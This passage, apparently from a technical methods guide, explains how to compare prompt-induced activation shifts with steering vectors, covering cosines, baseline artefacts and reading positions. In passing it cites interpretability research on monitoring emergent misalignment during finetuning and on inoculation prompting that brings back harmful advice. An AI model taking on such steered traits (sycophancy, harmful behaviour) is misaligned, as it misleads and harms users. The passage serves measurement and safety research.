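Tokens with larger shifts have more influence on the mean shift. In an invented answer of ten tokens, nine shift by (0, 1) and one shifts by (11, 0). The mean shift is (1.1, 0.9), and its cosine with a steering vector along (1, 0) is 0.77, although nine of the ten tokens moved at a right angle to the vector. If we rescale every shift to length 1 before averaging, the mean becomes (0.1, 0.9) and the cosine falls to 0.11. The plain mean describes the total movement, while the rescaled mean is closer to the direction in which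 a typical token moved. A large gap between the two cosines is a sign that a few tokens dominate the plain mean.

### Where to read the hidden state

Researchers read hidden states at the end of the role prompt, the last token before the answer, or the first token of the answer, or take the mean over the whole answer, and these choices are not interchangeable.

Researchers can't measure the shift at the last token of the role prompt by subtracting activations from a run without the prompt, because that run doesn't contain the token. A neutral prompt of equal length has a token in the same position, but it is usually a different word. Researchers can still contrast role prompts with each other at that position, as Qin and colleagues did.

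They wrote 75 role descriptions at five levels of social scale, from individuals such as a worried parent to national and global figures such as the president of the World Bank. Using five prompt wordings and 240 questions, they collected 90,000 in-character answers from each model. They averaged the hidden states for each role, then subtracted the mean for the two lowest levels from the mean for the two highest. The resulting axis runs from small-scale to large-scale roles. It is the difference between two groups of role prompts, so it isn't a prompt shift in the strict sense.

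In a second, controlled test, Qin and colleagues used teacher forcing to give Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the same answer under every role for 48 of the questions, with answers up to 256 tokens long. They built a new axis at each of four reading positions at layer 18 and checked whether the projections of the 75 roles followed the five levels. In a separate experiment, they systematically varied the scale, subject and tone of 160 artificial role descriptions and measured how much of the variation in projections the scale accounted for after controlling for subject and tone.

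| Reading position | Rank correlation with level, Qwen3-8B | Rank correlation with level, Llama-3.1-8B | Variation due to scale, Qwen3-8B | Variation due to scale, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the role prompt | 0.965 | 0.940 | 0.937 | 0.743 |
| End of the question | 0.943 | 0.954 | 0.553 | 0.381 |
| Last token before the answer | 0.958 | 0.932 | 0.864 | 0.714 |
| Mean over the fixed answer | 0.934 | 0.964 | 0.036 | 0.153 |

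The rank correlations are high everywhere, including over identical answers, so the ordering of roles doesn't depend on the models choosing different words. The share of variation due to scale, however, drops to 3.6% over the answer in Qwen. Part of the drop occurs because the questions and answers add variation of their own. This variation is absent at the end of the role prompt, where the hidden state is the same for every question because it can't depend on later tokens. The drop alone therefore doesn't show that the role's effect has nearly faded. These numbers come from projecting hidden states rather than prompt shifts. Subtracting a run on the same text without the role should remove much of the variation that the text causes, which is another reason to work with shifts.

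The directions can differ a great deal between token positions. In Qwen3-8B, the axis from the end of the role prompt had a cosine of only 0.160 with the original axis, which was averaged over the answers. Yet each axis ranks the roles almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.965 and 0.947, so two nearly perpendicular directions can track the same property. We can't tell how much of the gap is due to position, because the text also changed: the original axis came from answers that the model wrote freely in character. Still, a low cosine between a prompt shift and a steering vector might mean only that the two were read at different tokens.

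Ye and colleagues compared reading positions by how well the resulting vectors steered, again without measuring cosines. They tested 20 target behaviours, including mentioning coffee, sounding angry, refusing to answer and talking nonsense, with 16 source prompts for each. The source text was an instruction and a question, an instruction and a question followed by an answer that showed the behaviour, or the answer alone. They read activations at the last token or averaged them over all tokens, and built vectors by several standard methods. For every combination, they searched the same range of layers and strengths and kept the best result. A judge model counted a steered output as a success if it showed the target behaviour and was still readable.

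| Source text | Hidden states read | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | Last token | 0.336 | 0.506 | 0.586 | 0.476 |
| Instruction and question | Mean | 0.164 | 0.400 | 0.435 | 0.333 |
| With answer | Last token | 0.060 | 0.210 | 0.473 | 0.248 |
| With answer | Mean | 0.231 | 0.527 | 0.521 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | Last token | 0.078 | 0.241 | 0.330 | 0.216 |
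| Answer only | Mean | 0.119 | 0.193 | 0.281 | 0.198 |

The last token before the answer gave the best vectors on average, although in Qwen the mean over prompt and answer did slightly better. Keeping only the best result from a search can overstate how well a method works, so Ye and colleagues repeated some comparisons with layers and strengths chosen on separate questions. The last token before the answer still beat the mean over the answer alone, by 0.20 in Llama, 0.29 in Qwen and 0.28 in Gemma. They conclude that the useful signal lies mainly where the model is about to produce the behaviour. They note that an earlier study of a few persona traits reached a different conclusion.

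The grid doesn't show where to measure a prompt shift. Its "mean" covers every token in the source text, including any instruction, whereas the procedure above averages over the answer only. Also, the position that yields a strong steering vector may not be the one that best represents what a prompt does over a whole answer. The two kinds of reading do overlap, however. When Ye and colleagues took a direction from states just before the target behaviour and removed it from the vectors averaged over prompt and answer, steering success fell from 0.527 to 0.334 in Qwen, from 0.521 to 0.305 in Gemma and from 0.231 to 0.149 in Llama.

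Neither study measures the shift at the first token of the answer alone. That token's hidden state reflects the first word, which is often a stock opening such as "I", and helps determine the second. Either could make the shift there unusual, so it shouldn't replace the shift at the last token before the answer, where the hidden state determines the first word.

### A default, and what to report

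A reasonable default is to have the model answer under the prompt, check the token sequence, and then compare activations on that same answer between a run with the prompt and a run with no system prompt. This default uses accumulated shifts, with neutral prompts of equal length as a control. The steering vector needs its own comparison run, because sharing one would build in some agreement between the vector and the prompt's shift.

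The mean shift over the answer's tokens is the best main measurement when steering acts on every generated token. If the steering vector comes from a single position, comparing it with the prompt shift at that position is also useful.

| Position | What to report |
|---|---|
| End of the role prompt | Contrasts between prompts only, with the prompts that the contrast uses |
| Last token before the answer | Cosine and length of the shift, separately from the answer |
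| First token of the answer | The same, with the word that stands there |
| Mean over the answer | Cosine and length, with and without rescaling each token's shift, and how widely the lengths vary |

Each of these entries should include the model, the layer, the comparison run and the source of the answer text. If the cosines at two positions differ, it is better to report both than to average them. The average would describe neither position, and the difference may show where in the text the prompt and the steering vector have similar effects.

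## Choosing a steering vector whose agreement is not built in

Many steering vectors are themselves prompt shifts. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) take requests such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi" with and without an instruction to answer in JSON. They average the difference in last-token hidden states over many such pairs and steer with the resulting direction. In any model, this vector would have a cosine of 1 with the mean shift that the JSON instruction causes at the same token on the same requests, because the two are the same average.

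That cosine wouldn't even show that the vector can replace the instruction. Stolfo and colleagues tested such vectors for format instructions in Phi-3 Mini, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. Steering without the instruction raised the share of answers in the right format from about 10% to about 30%, compared with between 60% and 90% when the models got the instruction and no steering.

### Degrees of overlap

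The steering vector and the prompt shift usually share only some of their source material, and the amount they share affects what a high cosine can show.

| What the vector has in common with the prompt shift | What a high cosine can show |
|---|---|
| The prompt and the questions | Nothing, since both are the same quantity |
| The prompt, with new questions | The prompt does much the same thing whatever the question |
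| The meaning of the prompt, with new wording | Instructions with the same meaning move hidden states the same way |
| Only the trait, because the vector comes from text without instructions | The prompt moves hidden states in a direction that goes with the trait even when nobody asks for it |

Only the last row tests whether prompting resembles steering with an independent vector. The other rows are still useful because they show how high a cosine gets when agreement is nearly guaranteed.

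Sampedro Mazon and colleagues extracted each of six occupational role vectors 30 times, using the same prompts and questions but sampling new answers each time. They set the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are, to 1. Depending on the role, the mean cosine between two extractions was 0.92 to 0.98 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.91 to 0.95 in Llama-3.1-8B. For each role, they also built one vector from questions inside the role's field and another from questions outside it. These two vectors agreed better with each other than with vectors for other roles.

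*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) reports how much trait vectors change when the prompts behind them are reworded. The paper covers seven traits, including honesty and sycophancy, in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each vector was the difference between hidden states under five system prompts that encouraged the trait and five that discouraged it. When GPT-4.1 paraphrased all the prompts, the new vectors had a mean cosine of 0.88 with the originals. The lowest was 0.65, for power-seeking in Qwen2.5-7B. So if a sycophancy prompt's shift has a cosine of 0.85 with a vector made from paraphrases of that prompt, they agree about as well as vectors from two wordings of the same prompts, and we learn little about sycophancy that isn't prompted.

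Nghiem and colleagues also rebuilt the vectors from random subsets of three prompts on each side. The rebuilt vectors had a higher mean cosine with the originals, 0.94, but the subsets were drawn from the same prompts used to build the originals.

### The effect of a shared comparison run

Two vectors can also agree because someone subtracted the same hidden states from both. Suppose we measure the shift from a sycophancy prompt, make a steering vector from other material, and subtract one average over unprompted runs from each. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the random errors in the average for the prompt, the average for the vector's material and the shared unprompted average. If neither the prompt nor the other material has any real effect, we are comparing $a-c$ with $b-c$. When the errors are independent with mean zero, the products of different errors average to zero, and we get

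$$E[(a-c)\cdot(b-c)] = E\lVert c\rVert^2, \qquad E\lVert a-c\rVert^2 = E\lVert a\rVert^2 + E\lVert c\rVert^2$$

If all three errors have the same variance $V$, where $V$ is the expected squared length, the cosine comes out at about

$$\frac{V}{\sqrt{2V \cdot 2V}} = \frac{1}{2}$$

There is also a geometric way to see this. In a space with thousands of dimensions, three independent random points are usually almost the same distance from each other, so they form a nearly equilateral triangle. The angle at $c$ is then close to 60 degrees, which has a cosine of 1/2. (If the noise is concentrated in a few directions, individual results vary more around this value.)

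The error in an average shrinks with the number of hidden states in it. If the averages contain $n_a$, $n_b$ and $n_c$ independent hidden states with equal variance, the formula becomes

$$\cos \approx \frac{1/n_c}{\sqrt{\left(\frac{1}{n_a}+\frac{1}{n_c}\right)\left(\frac{1}{n_b}+\frac{1}{n_c}\right)}}$$

| $n_a$ | $n_b$ | $n_c$ | Cosine from noise alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.50 |
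| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.09 |

The unprompted runs are the worst sample to keep small. If there is no real effect, enlarging all three samples equally doesn't help, because the noise shrinks but keeps its direction.

Larger samples do reduce the artefact when real effects exist. Suppose the true shift and the true vector are perpendicular, each with squared length $S$, and the error in each average has variance $V$. The measured cosine is then about $V/(S+2V)$ instead of 0, which is 0.1 when $S = 8V$ and 0.01 when $S = 98V$. The artefact matters most for prompts with weak effects and for small samples.

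Sharing the prompted run has the same effect as sharing the unprompted one. But if the shared run is added in one difference and subtracted in the other, noise pushes the cosine towards −1/2. This can easily happen with the procedure recommended for prompt shifts, which subtracts the hidden states of a flattering answer without the prompt. If we then make a steering vector by subtracting a plain answer from the same flattering answer, both without the prompt, we subtract the unprompted flattering run in the shift and add it in the vector. The bias should be weaker than −1/2 here, because the two runs in the shift have the same text and much of their noise cancels. It still makes sense to use different answers for the vector.

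To keep the samples disjoint, we divide the questions at random into two halves, measure the prompt shift on one half and extract the vector from the other, using separate unprompted runs for each. The errors are then independent, and their expected inner product is zero. Each average uses only half the data, but we can swap the halves, repeat the comparison and average the two cosines.

The role vectors of Sampedro Mazon and colleagues are an example of vectors that share a run. The default activation in their formula is indexed by question and run but not by role, so all six roles subtract the same default answers. This tends to make different roles look more alike. The bias works against the researchers' conclusion, which is that roles are separable, but it would help anyone trying to show that two vectors agree.

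Using disjoint sets of questions removes shared noise, but two unrelated instructions may still move the model away from its uninstructed state in partly the same direction. Fine-tuning has a similar effect. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) measured the shifts of 24 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B-Base from the base model. All 276 pairwise cosines were positive, largely because the shifts all shared a direction.

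### Where steering vectors come from

The table lists the main sources of steering vectors, roughly from least to most independent of a prompt shift. The details of a particular vector can move it up or down.

| Source | How to make the vector | What it adds of its own |
|---|---|---|
| Contrasting system prompts | Subtract hidden states under a prompt that discourages the trait from those under one that encourages it | The effect of the discouraging prompt, with a minus sign |
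| Demonstrations | Put worked examples of the behaviour in the context | The topics and format of the examples |
| Descriptive text | Contrast passages about people with and without the trait | The subject matter and narrative voice |
| Contrasting answers | Follow the same question with an answer that shows the trait or one that doesn't | The wording, length and tone of the answers |
| Labelled probes | Train a classifier on hidden states and use its weights | Anything else that helps to separate the labelled groups |
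| Training on outputs | Adjust a vector until the model gives the desired answers | Any direction that makes those answers likelier, including ones the model seldom uses |
| Sparse autoencoders | Choose from a large set of directions learned from general text | Whatever else the chosen direction responds to |

*Persona Vectors* (Chen et al., 2025) derives steering vectors from contrasting system prompts, a method many others have adopted. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) used it for 240 traits. For each trait, a language model wrote five pairs of encouraging and discouraging prompts, and the vector was the average hidden state over the answers to the encouraging prompts minus the average over the answers to the discouraging ones. The subtraction removes some of the effect that any instruction would have. But suppose we compare the vector with the shift caused by the same encouraging prompt. If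 the encouraging and discouraging prompts have perpendicular effects $p$ and $q$ of equal length, the cosine between $p$ and $p-q$ is already 1/√2, or about 0.71.

Descriptive text can be very close to a prompt, even though it contains no command. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) needed vectors from models that had not yet learned to follow instructions, so it replaced the system prompt with a description of a character called Alex, for example one who calmly sets out to cause harm, and had the model continue a sentence that began "If Alex". Later tokens still get the trait from the earlier text through attention, as they do under a system prompt. Agreement with such a vector would show that the prompt's effect doesn't depend on being phrased as a command, but it wouldn't show that the effect resembles the trait in text with no description before it.

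Steering vectors made from contrasting answers avoid this if each answer follows the question without an added prompt. A vector may still be indirectly connected to a sycophancy prompt if the model originally wrote the flattering answers under that prompt. The prompt would have influenced their wording, even though the hidden states come from runs without it.

Training on outputs can also build in agreement. Heyman and Vandeputte point out that ReFT-R1, which learns a steering direction, trains it to make prompt-generated answers more likely. The vector need not be built from the hidden states of a prompted run, but all of its training targets come from a prompt. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison, between the activation change caused by a trait prompt and a vector optimised to bring out a target answer. The two come from different procedures,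 so their construction doesn't force them to agree. But a low cosine is hard to interpret, because several different vectors may produce the same answer.

A probe is only as independent of the prompt as its training labels are. A classifier trained to separate prompted from unprompted runs yields another prompt-derived vector, but one trained to separate honest from dishonest statements does not.

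A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to express each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The dictionary is learned from general text, so the prompt doesn't affect it, but the prompt can affect which direction someone picks. Ye and colleagues pick directions that are consistently active in their source examples. If those examples contain the instruction, this selects directions because they respond to prompts. Searching the dictionary for the direction closest to the measured shift is worse, because it selects directly for a high cosine. It is safer to choose the direction before looking at the prompt shift, using either a written description of what the direction responds to or its activity on uninstructed text.

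For a sycophancy prompt, I would by default build the main steering vector from contrasting flattering and plain answers, written by people or another model, with no instruction in the context. A second vector, built from paraphrased system prompts and different questions, is a useful reference. If the prompt shift has a cosine of 0.8 with the reference and 0.3 with the main vector, the prompt has a stable effect, but most of that effect is unrelated to the difference between flattering and plain text.

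### Testing new prompts on a vector made from prompts

Chen and colleagues also used persona vectors to monitor prompts. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as evidence that the hidden state at the last token before an answer predicts how strongly a prompt will bring out a trait. Both the vector and the hidden states in such a test come from system prompts. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, which adapts the method, extracts vectors with 20 questions and evaluates on 20 others. Using new questions avoids testing on the same material, but the result still concerns agreement between prompts.

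*Neural Transparency* ran such an experiment in the test of graded system prompts mentioned earlier, which covered eight traits in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. For each trait, the model answered 40 questions under both prompts in each of five contrasting pairs, giving 400 answers. A judge model removed answers that didn't show the intended side of the trait, and the researchers took the difference between the two sides' average activations as the persona vector. A language model then wrote 25 graded prompts for each trait, and the researchers projected the hidden state at each prompt's last token onto the trait's vector.

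| Trait | Share of variance in the projections explained by the requested level ($R^2$) | Equivalent correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy, sociality, formality, funniness, toxicity | 0.73 to 0.90 | 0.85 to 0.95 |
| Sycophancy, encouragement | 0.56 to 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Hallucination | 0.34 | 0.58 |

The shared-comparison artefact can't explain these correlations, because subtracting one fixed average from every hidden state would change all the projections for a trait by the same amount and leave $R^2$ unchanged.

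The test has other weaknesses. Claude Haiku wrote both the prompts behind the vectors and the test prompts, so the two sets may share stock phrases. The researchers chose the layer with the highest mean $R^2$ on the same test prompts, which makes the results look somewhat better than they would on new ones. They also compared the projections with the level they had requested, not with the model's behaviour. Shorter prompts got larger scores than longer ones with the same meaning, so the projection partly reflects length.

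Even a perfect correlation would be little guide to the cosine. If five prompts move the hidden state by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 units along the vector, and each also moves it 100 units at a right angle to the vector, the projections rank the prompts perfectly, but no cosine exceeds 0.05.

### Instructions compared with demonstrations

Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, compared two sources that are more distinct, instructions and examples. A model can learn that it should name capital cities from an instruction or from examples such as "Japan" followed by "Tokyo". The researchers used 50 simple tasks, including antonyms, translation and plurals, to test whether both lead to the same internal representation of the task.

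They worked with function vectors, which come from the outputs of attention heads:

1. Run the model on many prompts for a task and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Run it on uninformative prompts, and replace one head's output with its average from step 1. The rise in the probability of the correct answer is the head's score.
3. Select the 20 heads with the highest scores across tasks.
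4. Add up the average outputs of those heads for one task. The sum is the task's function vector.

The demonstration prompts contained ten examples, and the uninformative versions had shuffled answers. A larger Llama model wrote candidate instructions, and the researchers kept the five that worked best for each task. The uninformative versions of these instructions were random tokens, ordinary text or instructions for other tasks, matched to the originals in length and probability.

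Instructions and demonstrations shared 7 of their top 20 heads in Llama-3.2-3B and 4 of 20 in Llama-3.1-8B, with the same counts in the base and instruction-tuned versions. These overlaps are small but well above chance, since two random sets of 20 would share an average of 0.6 of the 3B model's 672 heads and 0.4 of the 8B model's 1,024. Davidson and colleagues found that the shared heads' average outputs for instructions and demonstrations became more similar in later layers. Short and long instructions resembled each other more than either resembled demonstrations.

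Both kinds of vector worked. In the best models, when the prompt contained no instruction, adding an instruction vector raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50%. Adding both vectors usually did better than adding one, but part of that gain comes from stronger steering, since in some models adding the same vector twice did about as well as adding both. The gain is therefore not enough to show that the two vectors carry different information.

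In a more informative test, the researchers combined heads selected with one kind of prompt and outputs recorded under the other. Accuracy fell with both combinations, but usually less with instruction heads and demonstration outputs than with the reverse. If both kinds of prompt worked through the same mechanism, we would expect little difference between the two combinations.

The design avoids a shared comparison run, because a function vector is a sum of averages with nothing subtracted. The uninformative prompts only help to select heads. Some agreement may still be built in, because both kinds of prompt end with the same question format and the head outputs may include a response to it. This would make the vectors more similar, so it can't explain why they differ.

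Function vectors aren't prompt shifts, and the tasks have short, simple answers, so we can't predict the cosine for a trait such as sycophancy from the overlap of 4 to 7 heads. Davidson and colleagues also acknowledge that their method might have missed a common representation. Still, their results are a good reason not to treat a low cosine between an instruction's shift and a demonstration vector as proof that the instruction doesn't act like an added vector, since it may act like a different vector.

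### When a vector made from prompts is legitimate

The steering vector doesn't need to be independent of prompt effects if the aim is to predict what a new prompt will do. It can be made from the effects of other prompts, provided that the test uses data that had no part in making it.

Kwon and colleagues' own experiment on inoculation prompting is a good example. In this method, developers fine-tune a model on undesirable answers while a system prompt explicitly asks for them. The model then tends to behave well without the prompt, but some other prompts bring the bad behaviour back. Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct this way, on harmful advice in one set of experiments and on answers in capital letters in another. They took the hidden state at the last token before the answer and averaged it over the training examples, all of which included the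 inoculation prompt. Then they measured the cosine between this average and the hidden state under each test prompt, and checked whether the cosine predicted how often the behaviour returned.

| Behaviour and model | Rank correlation using hidden states | Rank correlation using the similarity of the prompts' text |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful behaviour, 7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Harmful behaviour, 14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
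| Capital letters, 7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters, 14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

The reference vector comes entirely from prompted runs, and the cosines compare whole hidden states, so they would be poor evidence that prompts act like independent steering vectors. They are much more convincing as predictions of behaviour, because Kwon and colleagues measured similarity and behaviour on separate questions and predicted what the model actually wrote. They also showed that the hidden states predict better than the text of the prompts, which matters because anyone can compare two texts without access to a model's activations.

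This kind of test needs new prompts as well as new questions. Preferably, someone else should write the test prompts, and the layer should be chosen with a third set. Kwon and colleagues included the inoculation prompt itself among their test prompts, and that prompt could be expected to show both a high similarity and a strong return of the behaviour. Leaving it out would give a better estimate of how well the method predicts the effect of a prompt the model has never seen.

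## Computing cosines, projections and relative errors

Once we have a prompt shift $s$ and a steering vector $v$ from separate material, four numbers describe how they relate.

| Measure | Formula | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | $\dfrac{s\cdot v}{\lVert s\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$ | Do the two point the same way? |
| Projection | $\dfrac{s\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert}$ | How far does the prompt move the hidden state along $v$? |
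| Squared cosine | $\cos^2(s,v)$ | What share of the shift's squared length lies along $v$? |
| Relative error | $\dfrac{\lVert s-\alpha v\rVert}{\lVert s\rVert}$ | How close does adding $\alpha v$ come to the prompted state, compared with adding nothing? |

In an invented example, a model has hidden states with 4,096 entries, and a sycophancy prompt causes a mean shift of length 8 at some layer. A difference-in-means vector $v$ for sycophancy, computed from other texts, has length 10, and its cosine with the shift is 0.45. The projection of the shift onto $v$ is then 8 × 0.45 = 3.6. By Pythagoras, the part of the shift perpendicular to $v$ has length √(8² − 3.6²), or about 7.1.

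The squared cosine is the fraction of the shift's squared length that lies along the steering vector. A cosine of 0.45 gives only 20%, and reaching half takes a cosine of 0.71. Squaring also removes the sign, so a shift away from sycophancy with a cosine of −0.45 would give the same 20%. It is therefore best to report the squared cosine together with the cosine.

### Relative error and the length of the vector

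The cosine ignores length, but anyone who steers has to choose one. Let $b$ be the length of the added vector divided by the length of the shift, $b = \alpha\lVert v\rVert / \lVert s\rVert$, and write $\cos$ for the cosine between $s$ and $v$. Expanding the square gives

$$\frac{\lVert s-\alpha v\rVert^2}{\lVert s\rVert^2} = 1 - 2b\cos + b^2 = (b-\cos)^2 + (1-\cos^2)$$

The second form shows that the error is smallest when $b$ equals the cosine, where it is $\sqrt{1-\cos^2}$. This error remains because scaling $v$ can't remove the part of the shift perpendicular to $v$.

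Adding no steering vector gives a relative error of 1. The error exceeds 1 when $b$ is more than twice the cosine, which means the steered hidden state is farther from the prompted one than the unsteered hidden state is. This can happen even when the cosine is positive.

| Cosine | Share of squared length | Error at the best length | Error when $v$ is as long as $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.99 | 1.34 |
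| 0.3 | 9% | 0.95 | 1.18 |
| 0.45 | 20% | 0.89 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 0.44 | 0.45 |

In the sycophancy example, the best strength is $\alpha$ = 0.36, which adds a vector of length 3.6 and leaves an error of 0.89. Adding a vector as long as the shift ($\alpha$ = 0.8) raises the error to 1.05, and adding the difference in means at its full length raises it to 1.20. Steering with this vector therefore closes at most about a tenth of the distance to the prompted state, and a strength that many people would try first increases that distance.

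Heyman and Vandeputte found relative errors above 1 in Llama-3.2-3B at the layer where they added a constant sycophancy vector. They suggest comparing such errors with the relative error between two prompts that have the same meaning. If the relative error between two wordings of a sycophancy prompt is 0.6, we shouldn't expect a steering vector's error to be close to 0.

People usually choose $\alpha$ by its effect on behaviour, and that value may be well above the one that minimises the error, so reporting the error at both values is useful. Only the error at the chosen $\alpha$ adds information beyond the cosine, because the minimum error can be calculated from the cosine.

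### The cosine of the mean and the mean of the cosines

So far $s$ has been an average over many answers. We can average the shifts first and then compute one cosine, or compute a cosine for each answer and average those. The results can be very different. Suppose two answers give the shifts (1, 3) and (1, −3), and $v$ points along (1, 0). Each shift has a cosine of 0.32 with $v$, so the average cosine is also 0.32, but the mean shift is (1, 0), which has a cosine of 1 with $v$.

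With more questions, even very weak alignment can produce a high cosine. If $N$ shifts have the same length and the same cosine $c$ with $v$, and their remaining parts point in unrelated directions, the cosine of the mean is about

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{c^2 + (1-c^2)/N}}$$

| Cosine of each shift | Mean of 10 | Mean of 100 | Mean of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

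Real shifts usually share other directions besides $v$, and averaging doesn't cancel those, so their mean need not approach a cosine of 1. An exact formula covers the general case:

$$\cos(\bar s, v) = \frac{\sum_i \lVert s_i\rVert \cos(s_i,v)}{\sum_i \lVert s_i\rVert}\times\frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\lVert s_i\rVert}{\lVert\bar s\rVert}$$

The first factor is the average of the individual cosines, weighted by shift length. The second is the average length of the shifts divided by the length of their mean. It is at least 1 and grows as the directions of the shifts vary more. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* plots the same ratio for the pairwise differences used to compute steering vectors in Llama 2-7B-Chat, where values near 1 mean that the differences point in nearly the same direction.

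In the sycophancy example, if each shift had length 16, twice the length of their mean, the average cosine with $v$ would be about 0.23, compared with 0.45 for the cosine of the mean. When the shifts differ in length, the average cosine can also be higher than the cosine of the mean. For example, the shifts (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 10) have an average cosine of 0.67 with (1, 0), but the cosine of their mean is 0.20 because the long shift contributes most of the mean.

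Averaging the shifts gives a better estimate if they vary because of randomness in the sampled answers. For example, the single extractions of role vectors mentioned earlier had mean cosines as low as 0.91, but when Sampedro Mazon and colleagues split a role's 30 extractions into two random halves and averaged each half, the two averages had a mean cosine of at least 0.993. If the prompt instead has a different effect on each question, the mean may describe a shift that occurs on none of them.

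We should therefore report both the cosine of the mean and the mean of the cosines. The first shows whether the prompt's average effect points along $v$. The second measures how well $v$ fits a typical case, which matters because steering adds $v$ in every case. To compute the second, we need to average in the same order as for the shift itself, first over the tokens of an answer and then over answers. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment (2026)*, which builds steering vectors from the changes that fine-tuning makes to activations, also averages in this order.

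If the shifts' cosines with $v$ have a low mean, the shifts may be scattered, or they may share a direction other than $v$. To tell these apart, we can compute each shift's cosine with the mean shift. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) did this in *Small Vectors, Big Effects* for shifts caused by steering instead of prompting. They trained vectors to improve mathematical reasoning in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, added one at an early layer and followed the resulting change through later layers. The average cosine between a token's shift and the mean shift never fell below 0.3, but the average cosine with the vector trained for the later layer quickly dropped to almost zero. So the shifts kept a common direction that differed from the direction of that layer's own vector.

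With few shifts, the cosine between each shift and their mean is inflated, because the mean includes that shift. For example, ten shifts of equal length at right angles to each other each have a cosine of 0.32 with their mean. Comparing each shift with the mean of the others avoids this.

Errors behave in the same way as cosines. If we add (1, 0) in the two-question example, we match the mean shift perfectly, yet each question is left with an error of 0.95. In general, the average squared error splits into an error of the mean and a scatter that no constant vector can remove:

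$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\lVert s_i-\alpha v\rVert^2 = \lVert\bar s-\alpha v\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i\lVert s_i-\bar s\rVert^2$$

A few tokens can dominate an average of per-token relative errors, because the prompt barely shifts them and dividing by a tiny length gives a huge ratio. If a token's shift has length 0.5 and we add a vector of length 4, the relative error is at least 7, and a few such tokens can push the average above 1. Dividing the total squared error by the total squared length of the shifts, then taking the square root, keeps these tokens from dominating.

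### A scale for projections

We can project either the shift or the raw hidden state onto $v$. Projection is linear, so the shift's projection equals the raw projection with the prompt minus the raw projection without it. Raw projections also depend on the rest of the text, so they don't isolate the prompt's effect. Suppose that in the sycophancy example, adding the prompt raises the raw projection from 31.0 to 34.6 for one question and from 22.0 to 25.6 for another. The shift's projection is 3.6 for both, but the second question's raw projection with the prompt is still lower than the first question's without it.

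This doesn't matter for ranking several prompts on the same text, because the unprompted projection is the same for all of them. Bringing a hidden state up to a target level requires the raw projection. Heyman and Vandeputte describe methods that do this by varying the steering strength from token to token, so that the steered states all have the same projection on the vector.

A projection of 3.6 has no meaning by itself, since it depends on the scale of the model's activations. It also can't be compared across layers without adjustment. For example, in the two Llama models and the Qwen model that Heyman and Vandeputte studied, prompt shifts get longer in later layers.

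A good unit is the gap between the steering vector's own positive and negative examples. If $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the means of the two groups, the prompt covers this fraction of the gap:

$$r = \frac{s\cdot v}{(\mu_+-\mu_-)\cdot v}$$

For a difference in means, $v = \mu_+-\mu_-$, so $r$ is the projection divided by the length of $v$. The sycophancy prompt moves the activations 3.6 / 10 = 36% of the distance from plain to flattering text along $v$. If $v$ is instead the weights of a classifier or a direction from a sparse autoencoder, its length is arbitrary, so we have to compute the gap between the two means along $v$ from examples.

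*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* uses an equivalent scale for raw hidden states, which puts the negative mean at −1 and the positive mean at +1. The means are 2 units apart, so our prompt moves a hidden state by 0.72, for example from −0.5 to 0.22. Unlike $r$, the position on this scale shows where the state started. If a model's unprompted answers are already near +1, a prompt has less room to make the model flattering.

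The groups may overlap, so their spread is also useful to report. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, aligned and dismissive activations hardly overlapped along the steering vector, even in early layers, while aligned and dishonest ones partly overlapped. In our example, a movement of 3.6 along $v$ is large if flattering texts have a standard deviation of 2 in that direction, but well within the ordinary variation between texts if the standard deviation is 12.

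Another option is to divide by the typical length of a hidden state at the layer. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues set their steering strengths this way to compare layers and models. This works for comparing sizes, but it doesn't show whether a movement is large for the trait. Whichever unit we choose, the reference states should come from the same kind of token as the shift, because the mean hidden state over an answer and the hidden state at the last token before it can have quite different scales.

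### Errors in the code

Several common mistakes produce plausible numbers, so nothing crashes and the result just comes out wrong.

The shift should be the activations with the prompt minus those without it, and the steering vector should be the activations with the trait minus those without it. Reversing one of these subtractions changes a cosine of 0.45 to −0.45, which someone could mistake for a finding. The sign of a classifier's weights depends on which group is labelled 1, and the sign of a direction from principal component analysis is arbitrary. If a vector has the right sign, the positive examples used to build it should have higher projections onto it than the negative ones.

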